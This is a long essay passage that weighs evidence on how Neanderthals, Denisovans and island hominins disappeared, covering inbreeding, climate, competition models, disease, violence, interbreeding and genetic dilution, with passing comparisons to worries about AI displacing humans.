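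Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained DNA from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France, many of them in the basin of the river Meuse. They found no close relatives among the individuals at Goyet. They also sequenced the DNA of one Goyet individual, who lived about 45,000 years ago, well enough to test for inbreeding.

The test works because a child of related parents inherits some identical stretches of DNA from both of them. Reshuffling shortens these stretches with each generation. If the parents' common ancestor lived *g* generations before the child, the average stretch is about 100/(2*g*) centimorgans (a unit of genetic distance) long. For a child of first cousins, *g* is 3 and the average is about 17 centimorgans. Neanderthals from the Altai mountains in Siberia have many stretches longer than 10 centimorgans, a sign that their parents were close relatives. Neither the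 Goyet individual nor a Neanderthal of about the same age from Vindija in Croatia has an excess of these long stretches.

The two studies are consistent because they cover different periods. A refuge population of 65,000 years ago lived about 700 generations before the Goyet individual. A stretch of DNA inherited through both parents from an ancestor that distant would average less than a tenth of a centimorgan, far too short to indicate recent inbreeding. The descendants of a few founders can be genetically similar and still have plenty of potential mates who are not close relatives.

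Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also checked whether harmful mutations built up over time, as they have in some species approaching extinction. They found no significant difference between early and late Neanderthals on three measures. Only five high-quality Neanderthal genomes exist, so the study could have missed a modest increase, but the results are evidence against a long genetic decline as the main cause of the extinction.

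A Neanderthal population collapse at the very end remains possible. The Goyet individual may have lived just before the sharp fall in effective population size that Fotiadou and colleagues infer. But their estimate relies on maternally inherited DNA alone, and geneticists have shown that sampling a subdivided population can create a false signal of recent decline. It is still unknown whether Neanderthals became inbred in their final centuries.

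Some groups may have been much more isolated. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* (Slimak et al., 2024) argues that researchers have neglected causes within Neanderthal society. Its main evidence is Thorin, a Neanderthal from the Rhône Valley whose lineage had apparently been separate from those of other late Neanderthals for about 50,000 years. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report a related maternal lineage in Belgium, so Thorin's relatives may have been more widespread than they seemed. His age is also disputed. Archaeological dating puts him at about 50,000 years old, but estimates from his DNA alone exceed 100,000 years. If those are right, he was not a late Neanderthal.

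### Cold

Europe's climate swung sharply during the Neanderthals' last 10,000 years, and cold reduced the plants and herds they depended on. The best evidence that this contributed to their disappearance comes from individual regions. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* (2022) shows that the Neanderthals' main toolkit disappeared from northern Iberia as plant growth and herds declined there. Neanderthals lasted longer in the Mediterranean zones, where plant growth varied less. Haws and colleagues note that at many sites across western Eurasia, a layer with no human traces separates the last Neanderthals from the first *Homo sapiens*. Where that gap is real, cold could have killed the Neanderthals or driven them out before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

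Climate alone does not seem to explain the Neanderthals' extinction across the continent as a whole. In *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia 145 ka to 30 ka*, Yaworsky and colleagues (2024) estimated how much land had a climate that suited Neanderthals. Around the time the Neanderthals went extinct, this area was about the same as at three earlier low points, 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, all of which they had survived. Yaworsky and colleagues suggest that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* may explain the different outcome. They also note that suitable land had stopped recovering to its earlier extent between cold spells, so the Neanderthals may have been in slow decline for a long time.

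*Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke et al., 2026) also found that very suitable habitat remained for both groups throughout the period, although the best areas moved and the social networks connecting them changed. Cold seems to have made the Neanderthals fewer and more scattered, and so more vulnerable to anything else that went wrong.

### Competitive exclusion

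Two populations that live on the same limited resources in the same place usually can't both persist if one of them uses those resources slightly better. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. A standard equation from ecology shows how it would work in a single valley:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − (*N* + *aS*)/*K*)

*N* is the number of Neanderthals, *S* is the number of *Homo sapiens*, *K* is the number of Neanderthals the valley can feed, and *r* is the Neanderthals' growth rate when food is plentiful. The factor *a* is how much of the Neanderthals' food one *Homo sapiens* uses up relative to one Neanderthal.

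Before anyone else arrives, *S* is zero and the Neanderthal population grows to *K*. Then a few *Homo sapiens* settle and hunt the same deer, so *a* is 1. Suppose they can feed 25% more people from the valley than the Neanderthals could. When the two groups together reach *K*, the Neanderthal population stops growing, but the *Homo sapiens* population can still grow. Each additional newcomer pushes the total further above the level at which the Neanderthals can maintain their numbers.

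The *Homo sapiens* population in the valley eventually levels off at 1.25*K*. The bracket in the equation is then −0.25 for the few remaining Neanderthals. If *r* is 2% a year, their population shrinks by 0.5% a year. At that rate it halves about every 140 years and falls from 1,000 to fewer than ten in a little over 900 years.

None of this requires hostility. A band of 25 people that declines by 0.5% a year has one more death than births every eight years. Its members would notice that they had to walk farther to find deer and went hungry in more winters, but they might never connect this with the strangers nearby, who might not know they were doing harm. This is the process behind Bengio and colleagues' comparison of AI with an invasive species.

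Under the same equation, exclusion fails if the newcomers lived partly on other food, such as fish and birds, and *a* fell below 0.8. A small Neanderthal population could then recover, and both groups would persist. So the theory depends on the two groups having lived in much the same way. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that the two groups exploited similar niches. They also argued that the Neanderthals' range shrank southwards as *Homo sapiens* expanded, during a mild phase when the climate would have let the Neanderthals keep their range.

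Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* across the changing climate of the last ice age. Abrupt climate shifts mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but they were not the main cause of the extinction overall. He could reproduce the extinction realistically only by making *Homo sapiens* considerably better at exploiting scarce food. If he is right, a more capable population displaced the Neanderthals.

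### Thousands of simulated Europes

Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues (2026) challenge that conclusion in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, published in *Science Advances*. They estimated how plant growth, herds and competition from other predators changed across Europe between 55,000 and 30,000 years ago, and used this to work out how many people each area could feed. They then simulated human populations under a range of scenarios. In the simulations, changes in the food supply could not explain the extinction of Neanderthals across the continent. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* made extinction more likely "without requiring a selective advantage", and the stability of both populations depended mainly on connections between groups.

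Rueda (2026), in *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales*, reports that Neanderthals died out in only 2% of the simulations when *Homo sapiens* remained few. They died out in 16% when their bands were highly mobile, and in far more when they were not. *Homo sapiens* reached densities up to 25% higher than the Neanderthals', especially in central and eastern Europe. These regions were the main routes into the continent, and a steady flow of migrants could raise numbers there regardless of the migrants' abilities.

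Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) almost certainly describes the same study, given its subject, method and date. The researchers sorted the simulations into groups by outcome. One group contained 12,982 runs, and Neanderthals had vanished by the end of 98.2% of them, so they died out in at least 82% of all runs. This figure depends on which combinations of settings the researchers chose to try, so it is not the probability that the real Neanderthals would die out. Comparing the settings is more informative. In the simulations, climate rarely drove Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming *Homo sapiens* population grew large.

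Newcomers with no advantage could replace an established population because bands of hunter-gatherers sometimes fail, and their neighbours take over the land. Once *Homo sapiens* lived among the Neanderthals, some of that land went to *Homo sapiens* instead. The remaining Neanderthal bands were then farther apart, with fewer neighbours to provide partners or take in the survivors of a bad winter.

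The same thing would have happened to *Homo sapiens* if more of them had not kept arriving. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed the importance of this migration in a 2017 model in which the two groups are equally capable but migrants continue to arrive from Africa. *Homo sapiens* can therefore return to Europe after dying out there. Neanderthals have no outside population to replace them, so chance alone eliminates them given enough time.

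If this is what happened, *Homo sapiens* caused the extinction without superior capability being the reason, and the displacement argument loses its best-documented hominin case. Simulations can't settle the matter, because models with and without an advantage for *Homo sapiens* both end in extinction. The two explanations may also overlap, since a lead in numbers that began with geography or luck could have grown into a lead in technology. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) adds a feedback to the effect that Henrich modelled: the techniques that a large population accumulates allow it to grow larger still.

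### Disease and killing

*Homo sapiens* arriving from Africa and western Asia could have carried infections that were new to Neanderthals. In a 2019 model by Gili Greenbaum and colleagues, each group's diseases harm the other, which keeps the two apart for a long time. Interbreeding then spreads protective genes, and the group that first gains enough resistance can advance into the other's territory. Greenbaum's team proposed that *Homo sapiens* gained this resistance first because it came from the tropics, where there are more diseases.

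Charlotte Houldcroft and Simon Underdown suggested in 2016 that *Homo sapiens* might have given Neanderthals infections including tapeworms, tuberculosis, genital herpes and the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. These are slow, persistent infections that can survive in small, scattered bands, unlike measles, which needs a large population. The idea is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, such as a Neanderthal skeleton with a pathogen shown to have come from *Homo sapiens*.

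The evidence for killing is hardly better. The usual example is Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal man from Iraq who died at least 50,000 years ago with a deep cut in a rib. In 2009 Steven Churchill and colleagues stabbed and shot pig carcasses with stone points and found that a light thrown spear could have caused the wound. Archaeologists generally attribute such weapons to *Homo sapiens*, so a *Homo sapiens* may have thrown it, but an accident or an attack by another Neanderthal is also possible. The cut had begun to heal, so the man lived for weeks afterwards.

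Neanderthals were certainly butchered at Goyet, in Belgium. Rougier and colleagues (2016), in *Neandertal cannibalism and Neandertal bones used as tools in Northern Europe*, identified 99 Neanderthal bones and teeth there, from at least five individuals. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the victims they could identify were unrelated women or girls and young boys, and chemical traces in the bones suggest that they came from elsewhere. It looks as if the killers attacked or captured outsiders. The killers were more likely other Neanderthals than *Homo sapiens*, since there is no good evidence that *Homo sapiens* was in Belgium at the time.

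In 2018 Judith Beier and colleagues compared head injuries in Neanderthals with those in *Homo sapiens* of the following millennia and found similar rates. This counts against the old view that Neanderthals were unusually violent, but it is little evidence about how often the two groups fought. Archaeologists have remains of only a few hundred Neanderthals from about 400,000 years, and people who die in an ambush seldom receive a burial that preserves their bones, so killing could have been common without leaving a trace. The best physical evidence that *Homo sapiens* killed Neanderthals is one damaged rib, and the rest of the case is based on what later humans have done to one another.

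### The Denisovans

Scientists identified the Denisovans in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone from Denisova Cave in Siberia. For years they had only a few bone fragments and teeth. Since 2019, they have used ancient proteins, which can outlast DNA, to assign larger fossils to the group.

| Fossil | Place | Basis for the assignment | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger bone and teeth | Denisova Cave, Siberia | DNA | About 200,000 to 50,000 |
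| Harbin skull ("Dragon Man") | Northeastern China | Proteins and maternal DNA | At least 146,000 |
| Xiahe lower jaw | Baishiya Karst Cave, Tibetan Plateau | Protein | At least 160,000 |
| Rib | Baishiya Karst Cave | Proteins | 48,000 to 32,000 |
| Penghu lower jaw | Seabed off Taiwan | Proteins | 190,000 to 130,000, or 70,000 to 10,000 |
| Molar | Cobra Cave, Laos | Shape, so less certain | 164,000 to 131,000 |

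The Harbin skull, which Qiaomei Fu and colleagues assigned to the Denisovans in 2025, showed for the first time what their faces looked like. It has heavy brows and a braincase as large as a modern human's. Together, the fossils show that Denisovans lived in environments ranging from cold, high plateaus to the tropics. A single change in climate seems unlikely to have wiped out such an adaptable population everywhere.

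The rib is the best evidence of how late the Denisovans lived. Even at the older end of its date range, it is more recent than most of the bones from Denisova Cave, and the younger end would mean that Denisovans outlived the Neanderthals. In 2019 Guy Jacobs and colleagues estimated from the DNA of people in New Guinea that one Denisovan population was still interbreeding with *Homo sapiens* about 30,000 years ago, though such estimates have wide margins of error. If the Penghu jaw dates to the younger of its two possible ranges, some Denisovans could have survived even later.

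*Homo sapiens* was living across much of eastern Asia by 40,000 years ago, so it overlapped with the Denisovans for thousands of years, and people alive today carry Denisovan DNA from interbreeding. Almost nothing else is known about how the Denisovans disappeared. Hundreds of dated sites let researchers follow the Neanderthals' retreat region by region, but there is no comparable record for the Denisovans. *Exploring Late Pleistocene hominin dispersals, coexistence and extinction with agent-based multi-factor models* (2022) describes both groups as completely replaced by people coming out of Africa, and calls the causes controversial. In its simulations, *Homo sapiens* left Africa several times, and most of these migrations only partly replaced the older populations, so the arrival of *Homo sapiens* did not guarantee that others would disappear.

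### The island hominins

*Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall, lived on the island of Flores. Its bones from the island's Liang Bua cave are between about 100,000 and 60,000 years old, and the most recent stone tools that archaeologists attribute to it are about 50,000 years old. The first signs of *Homo sapiens* in the cave date from about 46,000 years ago. The gap is short enough that *Homo sapiens* could have caused the extinction of *Homo floresiensis*, especially as *Homo sapiens* was already crossing the region on the way to Australia.

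Drought is a serious rival explanation. Michael Gagan and colleagues reported in 2025 that rainfall on Flores declined markedly between about 76,000 and 61,000 years ago. The dwarf elephants that *Homo floresiensis* hunted also declined, and they vanished from the record at Liang Bua cave at about the same time as the hominins. Thirst and a shortage of prey could have driven the hominins away from the cave, perhaps towards the coast and any *Homo sapiens* who landed there.

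*Homo luzonensis* is known from 13 small bones and teeth found in Callao Cave on Luzon in the Philippines. Its discoverers gave the remains a minimum age of 50,000 years, but a later analysis put them at about 134,000. No one has found evidence of when the species died out or whether it ever met *Homo sapiens*.

Other hominins had disappeared earlier. The last known *Homo erectus*, from Java, lived between about 117,000 and 108,000 years ago, probably well before *Homo sapiens* reached the island. Hominin species could evidently go extinct without *Homo sapiens* causing it, so an extinction that roughly coincided with our arrival is weaker evidence that we caused it than it would be if no hominins had died out before we arrived.

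### Fears of the time

The historian Peter Sahlins argues that people should also be wary of confident stories about the Neanderthals' end because theories of their extinction often reflect the fears of the societies that produce them (*News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*, 2026, an extract from his book *Neanderthals Among Us*). Coverage of the Cantabria study supports him. The researchers varied how far simulated bands moved and how close together they lived, but Rueda tells his readers that survival was a matter of *redes sociales*, the ordinary Spanish term for social media.

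The comparison with AI is open to the same suspicion, since people who worry that machines will replace them may be inclined to see replacement in prehistory. A theory that is popular in an anxious period may still be true, but its popularity is a reason to rely more on evidence that people's mood hardly affects, such as dates and genomes, and less on whichever explanation currently sounds most natural.

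There is perhaps an 85% to 90% chance that *Homo sapiens* contributed to the disappearance of the Neanderthals. The Neanderthals had survived comparable cold before, they disappeared within a few thousand years of *Homo sapiens* arriving, and simulations built on quite different assumptions also point to *Homo sapiens* as a factor. The chance that superior capability was the reason is close to 50%, because migration and population size might have been enough.

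For the Denisovans, 60% to 70% seems reasonable, but that estimate rests mostly on their overlap in time with *Homo sapiens* and on what happened to the Neanderthals, so it adds little independent support to the displacement argument. For *Homo floresiensis*, the chance is no better than even, given the drought. We can't estimate the chance for *Homo luzonensis*, because nobody knows whether it was still alive when *Homo sapiens* reached Luzon.

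## Interbreeding, and whether absorption counts as survival

Some Neanderthals and Denisovans had children with *Homo sapiens*, and billions of people now descend from them. An optimist could therefore say that *Homo sapiens* absorbed its relatives instead of displacing them. How far this is true depends on how many Neanderthals joined our ancestry and which way the genes moved, and is a separate question from whether it is reassuring.

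### Finding and dating the mixture

The first genetic clue to interbreeding was that Neanderthals share more variants with people outside Africa than with Africans. Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012), in *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, considered two explanations. *Homo sapiens* might have interbred with Neanderthals after leaving Africa. Or Neanderthals and today's non-Africans might both descend from the same part of an ancient African population that was divided before the Neanderthal line left it.

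The length of the shared DNA distinguishes between these explanations. The child of a Neanderthal and a *Homo sapiens* has whole Neanderthal chromosomes. Reshuffling in later generations breaks these into shorter pieces, which average about 100/*t* centimorgans after *t* generations. They are about 10 centimorgans long after ten generations and 0.06 after 1,700 generations, or roughly 50,000 years. Pieces left over from a division in Africa before the Neanderthals existed would be several times shorter still. Sankararaman and colleagues calculated that Neanderthal genes last entered the ancestors of Europeans between 37,000 and 86,000 years ago, which is far too recent for the African explanation.

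Ancient genomes give a narrower date because they come from people who lived soon after the mixing, when the Neanderthal segments were still long. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) studied people from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia who lived about 45,000 years ago. The lengths of their Neanderthal segments imply that the mixing happened 56 to 98 generations earlier. Radiocarbon dating puts one of the Ranis individuals between 43,400 and 46,580 years ago. At 29 years per generation, adding 56 generations to the younger date and 98 to the older one places the mixing about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

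The Neanderthal segments in these people overlap with those in living people more than expected by chance, which suggests that both groups inherited them from the same mixing. In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) studied the genomes of 59 ancient and 275 living people. They similarly attribute the vast majority of Neanderthal ancestry to one extended period of mixing, between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

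Some groups mixed again later. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that all 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA. Four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Although they belonged to the species that eventually prevailed, the groups with such recent Neanderthal ancestors contributed little or nothing to later populations. The Ranis people, who were also *Homo sapiens*, left no known descendants. Sümer and colleagues estimate that their population numbered only about 300.

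### How much archaic DNA people carry

Most people outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA, and some African groups have up to 1.5%, according to Live Science's *Humans and Neanderthals interbred*. The African share came from *Homo sapiens* who mixed with Neanderthals in Eurasia and whose descendants moved back to Africa. The Denisovan figures in this table are commonly cited estimates, which vary with the method.

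| Population | Neanderthal ancestry | Denisovan ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | None in some groups, up to 1.5% in others | Almost none |
| Europe and western Asia | About 2% | Almost none |
| East Asia | About 2%, slightly more than in Europe | About 0.1–0.2% |
| South Asia and Indigenous America | About 2% | About 0.1–0.2% |
| New Guinea and Aboriginal Australia | About 2% | About 3–5% |

In 2021 Maximilian Larena and colleagues reported that the Ayta Magbukon of the Philippines have even more Denisovan ancestry than New Guineans. Every population with Denisovan ancestry also has DNA from the main Neanderthal mixing, so Sümer and colleagues infer that the Denisovan mixing came later. *All together now* (Khan 2024) describes separate episodes of Denisovan mixing with the ancestors of South, Southeast and East Asians. Neanderthals and Denisovans also interbred with each other. In 2018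 Viviane Slon and colleagues reported that a bone from Denisova Cave came from a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father.

### What natural selection removed and kept

The original Neanderthal share was probably larger than 2%. Khan reports that geneticists generally assume it was closer to 10%, and that the geneticist David Reich has suggested it could have been as high as 20%. The Ranis and Zlatý kůň individuals had only 2.9% Neanderthal ancestry about 80 generations after the mixing. If the share started at 10%, natural selection removed most of it in little more than 2,000 years.

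Selection thoroughly removed Neanderthal DNA from five large regions of our chromosomes, which geneticists call Neanderthal deserts. The Ranis genomes also have none in these regions, and the Zlatý kůň genome has a single piece in one of them.

*Homo sapiens* didn't have to be better adapted for selection to remove Neanderthal DNA. In a small population, slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance. Selection has almost no effect on a mutation that leaves its carriers with one fewer child in every 10,000 if the population has an effective size of 2,000, but it can slowly remove the same mutation from a population of 20,000. A Neanderthal parent passed on many of these mutations together, so their combined harm could be large in the first few generations. *The Strength of Selection against Neanderthal Introgression* (2016) found that the difference in population size could account for much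 of the loss.

Some Neanderthal DNA spread because it was useful. *Unraveling Human History* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, 2024) lists variants that affect immunity, skin pigmentation and metabolism. In 2021 Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo linked a group of Neanderthal variants to a 22% lower risk of severe COVID-19. The best-known Denisovan example is a version of the gene EPAS1 that helps most Tibetans live at high altitude, as Emilia Huerta-Sánchez and colleagues showed in 2014.

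### Homo sapiens DNA in Neanderthals

Genes also moved from *Homo sapiens* into Neanderthals, though apparently long before the Neanderthals disappeared. In *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans* (2024), Li, Comi and colleagues searched Neanderthal genomes for stretches with unusually high diversity, which should indicate *Homo sapiens* DNA because *Homo sapiens* was the more diverse population. They estimated that *Homo sapiens* DNA makes up 3.7% of the genome of a Neanderthal from the Altai mountains, who lived about 120,000 years ago, and 2.5% of the genome of the Vindija Neanderthal, who lived some 75,000 years later.

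This DNA seems to have arrived in two episodes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Early humans migrated out of Africa several times, DNA study suggests* dates the first to 250,000–200,000 years ago and the second to 120,000–100,000 years ago. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026) also reports gene flow from a group related to early *Homo sapiens* around 200,000 years ago.

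The genetic diversity Neanderthals gained through interbreeding had made their population look larger than it was. Li and colleagues corrected for this and reduced the estimated population by about 20%. They think *Homo sapiens* ultimately absorbed a shrinking Neanderthal population. In Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*, Joshua Akey, the senior researcher, compares *Homo sapiens* to waves slowly eroding a beach.

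### Who had children with whom

Living people have much less Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA on the X chromosome than on the non-sex chromosomes. *Integrating sex-bias into studies of archaic introgression on chromosome X* (Chevy, Huerta-Sánchez and Ramachandran, 2023) combined published estimates and found an average sevenfold difference. Either selection removed this DNA from the X chromosome or less of it arrived there in the first place.

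In *Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased* (2026), Alexander Platt, Daniel Harris and Sarah Tishkoff looked for *Homo sapiens* DNA on Neanderthal X chromosomes. They found 62% more of it there than on the other chromosomes, relative to an even spread. They concluded that interbreeding was mostly between Neanderthal men and *Homo sapiens* women.

*Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation* (Platt and Tishkoff, 2026) explains why this finding counts against selection. If Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* genes had worked badly together on the X chromosome, Neanderthals should have lost *Homo sapiens* DNA from it, just as *Homo sapiens* lost Neanderthal DNA, but they had extra. If Neanderthal X chromosomes had been full of harmful mutations, selection should have favoured *Homo sapiens* replacements in the most functionally important parts, but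 the extra DNA was mostly in other parts.

A bias in who mated with whom would leave such a pattern because women have two X chromosomes and men have one. Suppose a *Homo sapiens* woman and a Neanderthal man have a son and a daughter. Two of the children's three X chromosomes come from their mother, compared with half of their non-sex chromosomes. Her share of the X chromosomes is therefore 33% higher than her share of the non-sex chromosomes.

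One generation of such couples, however one-sided, could not produce an excess of 62%. It would also leave *Homo sapiens* with only 1.5 times as much Neanderthal DNA on the other chromosomes as on the X, not seven times. The bias would have to continue among the couples' descendants, for example if women with *Homo sapiens* ancestry kept having children with Neanderthal men. Platt and colleagues favour a lasting mate preference over biased migration, but they don't rule out a mixture of causes.

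Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, calls the evidence for the excess "not compelling". Four other chromosomes have higher estimated *Homo sapiens* ancestry than the X, and methods for finding this DNA miss a lot of it, probably at different rates on different chromosomes. The DNA also comes from mixing about 250,000 years ago, and couples may have formed differently during the main period of contact, 200,000 years later.

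Even a perfect genetic measurement couldn't show whether the matings were consensual, because a child inherits half of each parent's DNA whether its parents chose each other, their families arranged the match or one of them was a captive. "Mate preference" in these models only means that some pairings produced children more often than others. Platt told Live Science, "I have no idea whose preference is being expressed here." Archaeology is little help because no known site shows the two groups living together, according to Live Science's *Neanderthal DNA still survives in our human family tree* (2026). Neither optimists nor pessimists can therefore use the interbreeding to show whether it came from affection or conquest.

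### How dilution could end a population

Interbreeding could make a population disappear without anyone dying early. Suppose that newcomers make up 1% of the people who have children in each generation, and that everyone has equally many children. The original population's share of ancestry after *t* generations is then

0.99<sup>*t*</sup>

The share of the community's ancestry that comes from its original members falls to half after about 69 generations, or some 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. After about 390 generations, or nearly 10,000 years, it falls to 2%, though the community might be as large and its members as healthy as ever. This shrinking of a population's own ancestry as newcomers keep breeding into it is called genetic dilution.

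Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) applied this idea to the Neanderthals in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*. They assume a set of Neanderthal tribes of constant size, next to a *Homo sapiens* population large enough never to run out of migrants. Newcomers arrive every 50, 100 or 150 years and replace an equal number of residents. Their genes have time to mix through the tribe before the next arrival. Neither group's genes offer any advantage, and the model contains no disease, bad weather or fighting.

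If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the tribe at each arrival, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after *j* arrivals is (1 − χ)<sup>*j*</sup>, the same formula as in the simple example. Amadei and colleagues count replacement as almost complete when 99% of people have two *Homo sapiens* copies of a given gene, which means Neanderthal copies make up about 0.5% of the total. If newcomers make up 5% of the tribe and arrive once a century, near-complete replacement takes 103 arrivals, or about 10,300 years. Across all their settings, they find that replacement within 10,000 to 30,000 years requires newcomers to make up between 0.8% and 8% of the tribe at each arrival.

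Those are small numbers, and like Kolodny and Feldman's migration model, this one doesn't require *Homo sapiens* to have had any superior ability. But the process takes longer than the roughly 7,000 years of overlap in Europe. Amadei and colleagues justify the longer period partly by counting much earlier contact in western Asia. For absorption to finish within 7,000 years, newcomers would have to supply nearly 2% of the parents in every generation, which is possible but would leave obvious traces in the last Neanderthals.

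### The missing mixed Neanderthals

Those traces should be easy to find. The Goyet Neanderthal with the high-quality genome lived about 2,000 years after *Homo sapiens* reached northwestern Europe. If dilution had begun there when *Homo sapiens* arrived, over a quarter of this person's ancestry should have come from *Homo sapiens* even at a rate of 0.8% every 50 years, and more than half at 1% per generation.

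Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry in the Goyet individual or in any other late Neanderthal. Even 500 generations after mixing, some inherited pieces of DNA should still be longer than 1 centimorgan. The longest candidate piece in the ten Neanderthals they tested was 0.41 centimorgans, which is consistent with much older mixing. Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none shows recent mixing. *Homo sapiens* ancestry was also lower in the later Vindija Neanderthal (2.5%) than in the Altai one (3.7%), whereas steady dilution would have raised it, although two individuals from distant places can't establish a trend.

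Amadei and colleagues reply that gene flow was probably uneven. On their account, most Neanderthals of about 40,000 years ago already had largely *Homo sapiens* genes, and those whom geneticists still recognise as Neanderthals came from rare, isolated communities. A few of the 16 could have come from such communities, but it is unlikely that all of them did. If half of late Neanderthals were mixed, the chance of finding 16 unmixed ones would be about one in 65,000. Many of the 16 came from neighbouring caves, so they are not independent samples, but even if they represent only five independent populations, the chance is about 3%.

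The reply also implies that people with roughly equal Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* ancestry were once common. None of the 16 Neanderthals or the 13 early *Homo sapiens* had such a mix. The most mixed was a man from Peștera cu Oase in Romania, with about 6% to 9% Neanderthal ancestry.

Dilution may still have happened elsewhere. The Neanderthal DNA in living people resembles that of the Vindija Neanderthal in Croatia more than that of the Goyet one, so Bossoms Mesa and colleagues think most of the mixing took place outside northwestern Europe. Western Asia is a plausible location, though its warm climate has preserved little ancient DNA. But the dilution model of how Europe's last Neanderthals disappeared fits the genetic evidence poorly.

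### Losing members to Homo sapiens

The palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer has a different explanation for why all the early *Homo sapiens* genomes are mixed and the late Neanderthal ones are not. In *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026), he says late Neanderthals were probably "losing fertile individuals to *Homo sapiens* groups in a one-way process". The children of mixed couples would then have grown up among *Homo sapiens*, and the remaining Neanderthals would have stayed unmixed.

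The arithmetic of the dilution example also applies to population size. If a Neanderthal population that was only just replacing itself lost 1% of its potential parents each generation, it would halve in 69 generations, though its remaining members could still have purely Neanderthal genes.

A healthy population could make up for such losses, because those who stayed would have more land and food. In the competition equation used earlier for a single valley, Neanderthals whose numbers could grow by 2% a year would settle only about 2% below their normal level if 1% of each generation left. The losses would be serious only for a population that could hardly grow, and this may have been true of some late Neanderthal populations. Stringer says only that the process could have contributed to the Neanderthals' demise.

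His explanation also fits poorly with the evidence on sex bias. The number of women usually limits how many children a small population can have, so losing women would hurt it most. But if Neanderthal men fathered most of the mixed children during the main period of contact, then either the Neanderthals who left their groups were mostly men, or the fathers never left at all.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues list other possible reasons for the asymmetry. The early mixing may have occurred when the *Homo sapiens* population was small and about to expand, so that all its descendants inherited Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthals were already widespread, so genes that entered one local group might never have reached the others. Children of mixed couples might also have fared worse among Neanderthals.

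### How many Neanderthals joined us

Neanderthal DNA could have reached its present level through very few matings. Neves and Serva (2012), in *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans*, modelled two equally fit populations living in the same region. An exchange of one pair of individuals every 77 generations best explained today's share of Neanderthal DNA. Their model does not account for DNA that selection removed, so the true rate may have been higher.

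*Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (2004) found in simulations that if *Homo sapiens* had interbred freely with Neanderthals while spreading across Europe, the Neanderthal contribution to our genes would be "immense". Later discoveries showed that the two did interbreed, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Its simulations are still a reason to think that something limited the interbreeding, whether distance, custom, hostility or poor health in children of mixed parentage.

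The small share of Neanderthal ancestry in living people doesn't by itself rule out complete absorption. If *Homo sapiens* was between ten and a hundred times more numerous, absorbing every Neanderthal would have produced a mixed population with between 1% and 9% Neanderthal ancestry. The date of the interbreeding is better evidence against complete absorption. The Neanderthal DNA in living people comes almost entirely from one period that ended about 43,500 years ago, and the groups known to have interbred after that date either died out or left few descendants. The Neanderthals who survived longest in Europe are therefore mostly not our ancestors.

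### What absorption preserves

Leaving descendants is the lowest of the four standards for being treated well, and absorption clearly meets it. If seven billion people each have 2% Neanderthal DNA, together they carry as much of it as 140 million Neanderthals would have, though there were probably never more than some tens of thousands of Neanderthals alive at once. Different people also have different pieces of the Neanderthal genome, and in 2014 Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey reassembled about 20% of it from the DNA of 665 living people.

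But an absorbed group, by definition, does not survive as a distinct group. Nobody today grows up among Neanderthals or learns whatever language and customs they had. Neanderthals also lost control of their future as a group, even if some who joined *Homo sapiens* bands had a say in what those bands did.

The remaining standard is whether the stronger party gave weight to individuals' interests, and it may or may not have been met. In the dilution model, every Neanderthal might have lived a full life among family and never noticed that anything was ending, which is a much better fate than slow starvation at the edge of someone else's hunting grounds. But a Neanderthal captive among *Homo sapiens* might have left just as many descendants, so we can't tell from genes which of these lives Neanderthals had.

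Reich's hypothesis about the Neanderthals' origins shows how a group could keep its identity while most of its genes are replaced. He proposes that a population related to early *Homo sapiens* spread into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago with a new way of making stone tools. It interbred with the people already there at the edge of its advance, and local genes became more common as the population at that edge grew. In this account, the resulting Neanderthals kept the newcomers' toolmaking but had about 95% local ancestry.

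If Reich is right, the earlier Europeans' genes survived, while their culture gave way to that of newcomers whose own genes disappeared. Anyone who defines survival by DNA would have to say that the earlier Europeans won. But few parents would be reassured to learn that their grandchildren would have their genes but that strangers would take over their community, language and land.

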